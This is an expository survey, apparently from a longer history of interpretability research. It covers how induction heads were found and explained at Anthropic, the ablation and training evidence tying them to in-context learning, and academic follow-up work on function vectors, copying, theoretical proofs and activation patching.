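The charge of rediscovery is weaker for attention heads. Before 2021, researchers had described heads with predictable patterns, matched heads to grammatical relations and measured the effect of removing heads. Anthropic's "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" credited this work and said it differed mainly in its own goal, which was to explain the computation from end to end instead of describing attention patterns. It also said that most of its mathematics was not new. For example, Dong and colleagues had already split networks into separate paths in the same way.

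The advance was to explain how heads in different layers work together. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and anyone who studied that earlier head alone would misunderstand its role. Explaining how heads interact also helped with the old dispute over whether attention explains a model's behavior, by showing specific ways attention patterns can mislead. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are otherwise critical of the newer community, agree that interpreting pairs of heads went beyond earlier work, and say the discovery excited NLP researchers too.

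### People and money

Defenders of the newer community can also point out that Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it with much of the recent growth in interpretability research and with the subject's new popularity. Charities in the effective altruism movement, which is concerned with risks from AI, have given millions of dollars in grants. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked incoming PhD students what excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability.

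This doesn't refute the charge, because a community can attract hundreds of people and still waste some of their time on solved problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe also warn that some of the funding could disappear if the AI safety movement loses faith in the approach. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford urged the field to "diversify away from AI safety". As an example of the new work's wider value, Potts wrote that the discovery of induction heads had led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

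### What "entering the mainstream" can mean

Methods have spread in both directions between the two communities. NLP researchers have taken up circuits, while Nanda, who once listed probing as a non-mechanistic technique, told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes". Hewitt and Liang's probing control is still in use, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) both adapt it to new tasks.

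Many NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic without changing their methods. They did so to show that they were part of the discussion about mechanistic interpretability, or because students and funders were looking for work with that label. Counting papers with "mechanistic interpretability" in the title would therefore exaggerate the growth of circuits research, since some of those papers describe work that people would have done anyway under another name.

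The newer community moved from forums to general machine learning conferences in 2023 and held its first ICML workshop in 2024, but its members rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP. Belinkov had publicly invited them to submit papers, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide in 2023.

Finally, "the mainstream" can mean a group of people. For example, company and university researchers wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* together, and in August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting on the field's next five years. This meaning is the most useful for deciding who deserves credit, provided that the history starts early enough to include the university researchers who were studying the insides of language models, with their own workshop and conference track, before Anthropic existed.

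## Induction heads as Anthropic found them

Chris Olah discovered induction heads at Anthropic, in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and Elhage and colleagues described them in December 2021. Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's improvement from information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The evidence that induction heads exist and copy text is strong, but the claim that they account for most in-context learning in large models was a conjecture, and Olsson and colleagues presented it as one.

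### How two heads complete a pattern

Take the text "Aunt Sally was out so I phoned Aunt", and suppose each word is one token. A two-layer model can predict "Sally" in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to the word before it and adds "the previous token was Aunt" to the residual stream there. It does the same at every position, so the stream at "was" receives "the previous token was Sally".
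2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Aunt" compares that word with what the previous-token head wrote at each position. The match is at "Sally", so the induction head attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head copies the word it attends to, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

If the attention score is 5 at "Sally" and 0 at the other seven words, "Sally" gets $e^5/(e^5+7)$, or about 95%, of the attention. If "Aunt" had not occurred before, the induction heads in Anthropic's small models would have attended to a special token at the start of the text and added almost nothing.

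A single layer can't do this. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$ and leave out information about position. In the first layer, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $e_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, e_j$, which depends only on the two tokens themselves. The final "Aunt" would therefore attend to "Sally" just as strongly if the text had begun "Cousin Sally". In the second layer, the stream at position $j$ also contains the output of the previous-token head. If that head has matrices $W'_V$ and $W'_O$ and attends only to the previous token, the score gains the term

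$$e_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W'_O W'_V\, e_{j-1}$$

This term compares the current token with the one before position $j$, and training makes it large when they match. The token at $j$ determines what the induction head copies but hardly affects where it attends.

The copying heads in one-layer models rely on learned statistics about which words tend to follow which, rather than on induction. They come closest to induction in the "Ralph" case, which works in one layer because a single token contains both the part to match and the part to copy.

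Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different design in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. There, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head then attends to the token one place after it. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind one diagram of Anthropic's two-layer model. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

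### A definition based on random tokens

Elhage and colleagues could recognise induction heads from their weights, but MLP layers make this much harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by what it does when a sequence of random tokens repeats:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token.
- **Copying:** its output raises the score of the token it attends to.

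Random tokens are a demanding test for induction heads because no token is a more natural continuation than any other. On ordinary text, a head that attends to plausible next words could be mistaken for an induction head.

To score prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention that a head gave to the right places. With only two copies of a sequence of $n$ tokens, the score is

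$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. Suppose the sequence is K Q Z M K Q Z M and a head has these invented weights:

| Current token | Where an induction head should attend | Attention there |
|---|---|---|
| Second K | First Q | 0.9 |
| Second Q | First Z | 0.8 |
| Second Z | First M | 0.7 |
| Second M | Second K | 0.6 |

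The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.16 on this short sequence, and only a few hundredths on the longer one Olsson and colleagues used. A head that put 0.9 of its attention on the current token's earlier copy, such as from the second K to the first, would score at most 0.1, even though it had also detected the repetition.

Olsson and colleagues called this the prefix matching score. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) call the same average, taken over ordinary text, the "induction score".

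In Anthropic's models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored high for attending to the right tokens but lowered those tokens' logits. These heads fail the copying test, so they are not induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not know what they were for.

### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th:

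$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. This means the model gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Olsson and colleagues usually quoted the score without the minus sign.

In every model with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, typically between 1 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, this was perhaps the first 1–2% of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. The overall loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. Learning a narrow skill such as arithmetic would barely affect this curve, so the bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions. Olsson and colleagues called this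 abrupt shift a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

Anthropic's researchers illustrated the change with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the bump, the models became much better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so an induction head should wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

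After the bump, the token-loss difference is about the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models predict better throughout the text, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, and the score only measures improvement after token 50. It therefore leaves out much of what makes large models good at using a prompt. It also differs from what many people mean by in-context learning, which is performing a task after seeing a few examples of it. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss-based measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of task, and acknowledged that it doesn't isolate particular abilities.

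### Six arguments for a larger role

Olsson and colleagues rated how well each of their arguments supports the claim that induction heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
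| 2. A change in architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| 4. The same heads do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The mechanism should produce in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |
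| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

Anthropic's researchers rated the overall evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something, as strong and causal in both kinds of small model and as medium in large ones.

The first argument is that two abrupt changes are unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance, and that more than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared during the bump. But the changes could have a common cause. For example, the models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. The timing is also less precise for the large models, because the team had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each, compared with 200 of each small model. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that explained the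 bump, although the small models' learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the bump.

The second argument comes from an experiment. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key, the vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ that other tokens are matched against, with the key of the token before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

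Here $\alpha$ is a number that the model learns for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In "Aunt Sally", the key at "Sally" can now include information about "Aunt", so a head no longer needs an earlier layer to provide it. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show it too. They did, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, but the change would help any mechanism that uses the previous token, not just induction. The team tested the change only in models with one or two layers.

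The strongest evidence comes from the more than 50,000 ablations that Olsson and colleagues performed, all on small models. They ran each model once to record where every head attended, then again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns held fixed. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing a head of another kind usually increased the in-context learning score, apparently because it damaged ordinary predictions and left more for the induction heads to improve. But holding the attention patterns fixed hides the importance of previous-token heads, because the induction heads keep attending to the right places without them.

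MLP layers make the ablations harder to interpret. An MLP layer might use the outputs of two heads but work with either one alone, so removing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite of the expected effect, and the team could not explain why. They did not run ablations on the large models because of the compute required. The compute needed to test every head grows roughly as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much.

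The fourth argument uses examples from the largest model. One head that passed the induction test on random tokens also attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another handled a made-up classification task with four labels, one for each combination of month or colour with animal or fruit. For example, "June grape" had the label 1 and "blue pear" had the label 3. The head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the correct category, compared with about 25% by chance. It had to match categories because the words themselves often differed. The cases are impressive, but the team selected them, and they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning such heads provide.

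The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work, not on measurements of in-context learning. A head that finds earlier cases and repeats what followed should become more useful as a text gets longer, because there are more cases to find. In the two-layer model, the only other plausible source of in-context learning was ordinary copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and improve far less as the text gets longer. This is a good argument that induction heads help, but it doesn't measure how much.

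Finally, Olsson and colleagues extrapolated from small models to large ones. Both go through the same bump, form the same heads and end with about the same score, so the simplest explanation is that they work in the same way. Ablations on the large models would have tested this directly, but the paper did not include them. Larger models also have more heads that could form other mechanisms, and the paper's main alternative hypothesis is that other combinations of heads form during the bump and together matter more than induction.

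### What others confirmed

Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, alongside their paper. Redwood reliably found induction heads in its own two-layer models and tested the explanation of how they work by replacing the heads' real attention patterns with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attended to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, exact matching of one token recovered about 65%, and matching two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, so the simple account of induction is correct but incomplete even in a two-layer model.

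The larger conjecture had no such confirmation. Elhage and colleagues had written in 2021 that induction heads appeared to be a central driver of in-context learning in models of all sizes. The 2022 paper was more cautious and called its evidence "preliminary and indirect". It also noted that the case is stronger for the bump than for the end of training, because other mechanisms could develop after the bump while the score stays constant. University researchers later tested the conjecture and found other heads that matter for learning tasks from examples.

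### Induction in a commercial model

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025), Olah restated the mechanism in terms of features. For any feature X, there can be a feature prev(X), meaning that X was present at the previous token, and a feature say(X), which makes the model produce X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). When X is present at the current token, an induction head attends to an earlier token with prev(X), then turns a feature Y at that earlier token into say(Y). Since X can be a meaning or a category as well as a particular word, this version suggests how the same mechanism could support more abstract matching.

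Later that month, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They split the attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token.

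Both steps of induction were there, but neither simply matched tokens. Heads at "Sally" attended to "Aunt" largely because "Sally" is a first name and "Aunt" is a title that comes before names. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match on, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and suspected that other heads compensate when some stop attending. The experiment provides causal evidence from a much larger model than those in the 2022 ablations, although it concerns a single kind of prompt.

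Luger and colleagues later found that induction heads in the early layers of the same model often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound, and then predicted another line break. The induction score misses such matches because it counts only identical tokens, so searching by score alone would underestimate how common induction is.

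Another 2025 result suggests a different reason why models predict tokens better later in a long text. In September, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* compared the features active in English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences of a paragraph and its translation shared more features than the first sentences did, whereas the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. The researchers took this as evidence that the model understands a text more fully as the text goes on. That could lower the loss on late tokens even where there is no earlier pattern to complete.

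### What Anthropic had that others lacked

The 2022 paper has 26 authors, but Catherine Olsson did most of the core research, with Olah as mentor. Olah had first noticed the bump in a two-layer model and connected it to in-context learning. Nelson Elhage built the attention-only models and ran the experiment with blended keys.

The team studying induction heads had a lot of support at Anthropic. The company had already trained the large models for other projects, and most of its technical staff had contributed to the training systems. Elhage and others had built Garcon, a tool for accessing the internals of a model of any size. Colleagues kept the computing cluster running when interpretability work required unusual jobs, and the team could often run its thousands of small ablations on spare capacity.

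It is unclear whether the work needed all of Anthropic's resources. The small models, which supplied all the evidence from ablations, had at most six layers and trained on about 10 billion tokens. A well-equipped university lab could probably have managed that. The large models would have been harder for such a lab to train, but they supplied weaker evidence. The earlier mathematical framework was at least as important as these resources, because the team learned from it what kind of head to look for and why a one-layer model would lack it.

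After Anthropic published its definition of induction heads, outsiders could look for them with far fewer resources. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used the definition to find likely induction heads in the publicly available models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, with computing power from the research group EleutherAI. The bump was harder for outsiders to study because they needed copies of a model saved throughout training, which Anthropic had made for its own models.

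## Induction heads in academic research

University researchers have tested Anthropic's conjecture about induction heads in larger models, and some have proved that training can produce the mechanism. Others have used induction as a test for new kinds of language model. Their results support the narrower claim that induction heads matter a great deal when a model has to copy or continue something in its prompt, but much less when it has to work out a task from examples.

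### Removing heads from larger models

Anthropic's 2022 ablations covered only small models and did not measure task performance. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova of the University of Amsterdam tested two much larger open-weight models on few-shot tasks, where the prompt includes a few examples. They ranked the heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads.

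In one task, the prompt labels four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeat two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 51.5% | 72.5% |
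| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with none. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. Hate speech detection was an exception, with no such difference in Llama.

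Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. On the letter task, this lowered Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as far as removing the top 1% of heads did. This suggests that the heads matter because of where they attend. However, the blocked positions included the labels in the examples, so a head that used the labels in some other way would have lost its information too. They acknowledged that experiments like theirs can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

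### Function vectors

Two academic groups, one of them David Bau's, had already independently found another mechanism in 2023. They showed that language models form a compact representation, called a function vector, of the task that a prompt demonstrates. If the prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the vector stands for something like "name the capital". An induction head could not produce "Cairo" by copying, because the word isn't in the prompt. When researchers add the vector to a model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model often does the task anyway.

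At Berkeley, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, the attention heads that carry these vectors. They used 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To score a head $a$ as a function-vector head, they:

1. averaged its output over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$;
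2. shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, which gives $\tilde p$;
3. ran the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and measured how much the model's probability $f$ for the correct answer $y$ rose.

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

For example, if the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 4% after "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:" and the replacement raises this to 9%, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks.

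In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the top heads of one kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores may therefore also remove some that carry function vectors, which Crosbie and Shutova had not controlled for.

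Yin and Steinhardt's solution was "ablation with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt:

- Without exclusion, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads.
- With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters was about as harmless as removing random heads.
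- Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, even when the experimenters spared the strongest induction heads. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size.

In the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects, so an experiment on that model alone would have missed the difference.

Excluding the overlapping heads doesn't show what they do. Yin and Steinhardt attribute these heads' importance to function vectors, but a head with both roles could matter because of either one. The evidence that function-vector heads are important in their own right is much stronger, because removing those with low induction scores still hurts performance so much.

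### Two meanings of in-context learning

The result changed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference, as Anthropic had. By this measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. They concluded that the choice of metric explained most of the disagreement with earlier work.

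A model can easily lower its loss on late tokens without improving its few-shot performance. Completing a repeated "Dursleys", for example, lowers that loss but doesn't help the model infer from two examples that it should name capitals.

Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning by loss and warned that their measure didn't isolate particular abilities. The Berkeley result therefore contradicts a common reading of their paper more than it contradicts the paper's central conjecture. It even somewhat supports the conjecture by providing causal evidence from models larger than those in Anthropic's ablations.

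A training experiment then showed how much of the token-loss difference comes from copying. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model while removing most of the incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on a token whenever it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred. In a text that says "Aunt Sally" twice, the second "Sally" doesn't count. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

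As a control, they trained another model for 5,000 steps, excluding the same number of tokens at random. At 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the control model 93.5%, but the HAPAX model only 13.3%.

The HAPAX model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require producing a new answer, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues left out such examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

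The ordinary model's token-loss difference improved suddenly during training, while the HAPAX model's got worse. But when the researchers calculated the difference only from tokens that exact copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared in the ordinary model too. This is strong evidence that the jump Anthropic observed mainly reflects copying. The few-shot results are less certain, because the accuracies are low and the main comparison used one training run of each model. HAPAX also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

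### Do function-vector heads start as induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined copies of seven models from the public Pythia series, saved at different points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, though they noted that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

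HAPAX partially tests this idea. Its models developed fewer and weaker induction heads but still formed function-vector heads, and they learned the tasks with new answers at about the same time as the ordinary model. A normal burst of induction is therefore unnecessary, but a small amount might still help, since HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the reverse and added text that trains copying. They inserted sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, often at the start of training and then less and less, while keeping total compute the same. The added sequences made little difference on standard benchmarks. On few-shot tasks from the function-vector research, the largest model, with a billion parameters, did better when trained only on natural text.

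Sabry and Belz conclude that stronger signs of induction don't guarantee better learning from examples. They also state in their abstract that copying practice reliably increased induction-head activity, but their measurements show this only for the two smaller models. In the largest model, which has a billion parameters, natural text alone produced higher early peaks in the induction score and more heads with positive scores (12, against 6 with copying practice). Copying practice therefore doesn't appear to have strengthened induction in that model, so its results can't show that strengthening induction fails to help.

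Sabry and Belz's ablations are more informative. Removing the top induction heads from the largest model lowered its few-shot score by 19.5% after natural training and by 14.5% after copying practice. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. Sabry and Belz suggest that the practice created redundant heads, so the model depended less on any one of them. They did not exclude function-vector heads, so removing those may have caused some of the drop.

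### Copying in order

The evidence for induction heads is stronger when a task requires a model to reproduce part of its prompt. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) showed models lists of 14 letters, with each list followed by a copy, and then asked them to copy a new list. They measured how often a model followed a recalled letter with the next one in the list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads reduced it to 0.90.

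Larger ablations are harder to interpret. The probability was 0.12 after removing 100 induction heads and 0.21 after removing 100 random heads. In the base version of the same model, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues did not draw their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, so their control is weaker than Crosbie and Shutova's.

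In another experiment, the researchers gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one of them. Most of the instruction-tuned models they tested favoured the word that had immediately followed the first occurrence. People recalling a list, by contrast, tend to remember neighbours on both sides. Removing induction heads weakened the models' preference, while removing random heads often strengthened it.

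Two other studies suggest that the importance of induction heads varies between models, even for fairly simple patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced accuracy on synthetic sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while a 3-billion-parameter model lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head significantly impaired copying in three small models but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage.

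Most of this work also identifies induction heads by their attention alone. Crosbie and Shutova argued that this was sufficient, but some heads in Anthropic's larger models attended to the right token and then made the model less likely to predict it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also found that a score based only on attention was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction than one that also measured copying.

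### Induction as counting

Theorists have asked why training produces induction heads. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) studies this question using Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each training sequence comes from a new chain with its own transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence.

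Suppose a chain with two states has produced A B A A B B A B A. The earlier A's were followed by B, A, B and B. An induction head at the final A can attend equally to the four states that followed an A, and their average gives B a probability of 3/4. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, write this as

$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s_T) = \frac{\#\{i : s_{i-1} = s_T \text{ and } s_i = s'\}}{\#\{i : s_{i-1} = s_T\}}$$

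where $s_T$ is the current state and $s'$ a possible next one. This is the observed transition frequency, and it approaches the true probability as the sequence gets longer. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to the count for each of the $k$ states. With two states, this gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. A cruder strategy would ignore the order and count how often each state has appeared. Since B makes up only four of the nine states, that strategy would favour A.

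The transformers trained by Edelman and colleagues first gave every state the same probability, then used each state's overall frequency, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to transition frequencies. Models with one layer never made the switch, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument that induction needs two. Training was much faster on chains in which overall frequencies carried no information. The easier strategy therefore seems to delay the better one, which may partly explain why induction heads appear so suddenly.

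Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find an induction head in a simplified transformer with two layers. At the start, the first layer spreads its attention evenly over the tokens. Training then increases its attention most to the token that carries the most information about the current one. In a Markov chain this is the previous token, because earlier tokens influence the current one only through it.

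For a chain with two states that repeats its current state with probability $p$, the push towards the token $d$ places back is proportional to the average of $(2p-1)^{d+1}$ over all training chains. If half the chains have $p = 0.8$ and half have $p = 0.2$, the average is 0.36 for one place back, 0 for two and about 0.13 for three. This fits what Edelman and colleagues had seen in real transformers, where the first layer developed a bias during training towards attending to tokens an odd number of places back, even though only the previous token was useful.

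*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to sequences in which the next token depends on several earlier ones. In their model, the first attention layer copies nearby tokens, an MLP layer selects which of them to match, and the second attention layer averages the tokens that followed earlier matches. A longer match can be more informative but is rarer. In the sequence above, for example, the final "B A" has only two earlier matches, one followed by A and the other by B.

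These proofs depend on convenient starting conditions. Chen and colleagues trained the three parts in separate stages and initially biased each first-layer head toward a different position, though their experiments gave similar results when all the parts trained together. Nichani and colleagues trained the first layer before the second, but the second layer was already slightly biased toward matching identical tokens. Edelman and colleagues' analysis of an even simpler model suggested that the second layer learns first. The proofs therefore show that models can learn induction through ordinary training methods, but they don't establish the order in which a real language model learns the parts.

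### A test for new architectures

Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts because every token can attend to every earlier one. State space models avoid this by compressing earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, but early versions were poor at recalling particular tokens. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used an "induction head" task to diagnose the problem. A special token appears once in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time.

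"Hungry Hungry Hippos", a 2022 paper, used a small test based on induction heads to compare state space models with transformers. Each model had to recall which token had followed an earlier appearance of a special token. Two-layer transformers scored 100%, while two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, where guessing would give 5%. The paper introduced a new layer, H3, that could remember earlier tokens and compare them with later ones, and it also scored 100%. H3 nearly matched a transformer at predicting ordinary text too, so the small test had pointed to a useful improvement.

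Gu and Dao (2023) tested Mamba, a state space model that chooses what to keep in memory based on the input, on a similar task. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba answered perfectly on sequences of about a million. None of the other methods they tested worked beyond twice the training length.

Mamba has no attention heads, so in this research "induction head" had become the name of a task rather than a model component. Solving the task shows that a model can recall a token, but not how it does so. The task is also easier than general induction because the same special token always marks what the model should remember, whereas any word might recur in natural text.

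*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) measures the heads themselves and compares ordinary transformers with two designs that reuse layers. A "grown" model starts shallow and gains depth by duplicating layers during training. A "looped" model runs the same block of layers several times. At the depth of an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, both designs gained more from context than the ordinary model and were more accurate on grade-school mathematics problems when given examples. The grown model also needed an estimated 26% less computation to train.

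When Kapl and colleagues removed the heads with the highest induction scores, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot accuracy than the ordinary one, and their predictions of late tokens worsened more. Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model descended from heads that already showed induction early in training. The importance of induction heads therefore depends partly on how a model is built. Function-vector heads also remained important in these models, so the finding doesn't restore induction as the sole explanation of few-shot learning.

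### What the academics added

Academic researchers built on Anthropic's account of how an induction head works, which is the starting point for every proof and most of the experiments. Their main contribution was to separate copying from other kinds of in-context learning, which depended more on better controls than on larger models. Excluding function-vector heads from an ablation takes almost no extra compute, and in 2022 Anthropic could already have trained a model without the incentive to copy. But function vectors were still unknown then, and academics later discovered them.

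Public models made much of this possible. Yin and Steinhardt, a team of two, could follow heads through training because anyone could download the saved copies of the Pythia models. Both groups had also become more careful about what the original evidence supports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still says ablations show that induction heads causally support in-context learning, but it limits the claim to attention-only models.

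## Testing whether a circuit causes a behaviour

Most of the evidence on induction heads comes from ablation, which shows how much worse a model does without a head but not what information the head supplied. Activation patching is more specific because it replaces the head's output on one prompt with its output on a second prompt that differs in one chosen way.

### Patching with two prompts

A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right continuation is "John". Let $d$ be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". With invented numbers, the experiment takes three runs:

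1. The researcher runs the first (clean) prompt and saves every activation. Here $d = 3.0$.
2. The second (corrupted) prompt gives $d = -2.0$.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one head's output at the last word with the output saved from the clean run. Now $d = 1.0$.

The fraction of the difference that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.0 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.6$$

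The prompts differ in one name, so any effect of the patch must come from that name. One patch is weak evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, notes that researchers normally repeat the experiment across layers, positions and prompt pairs.

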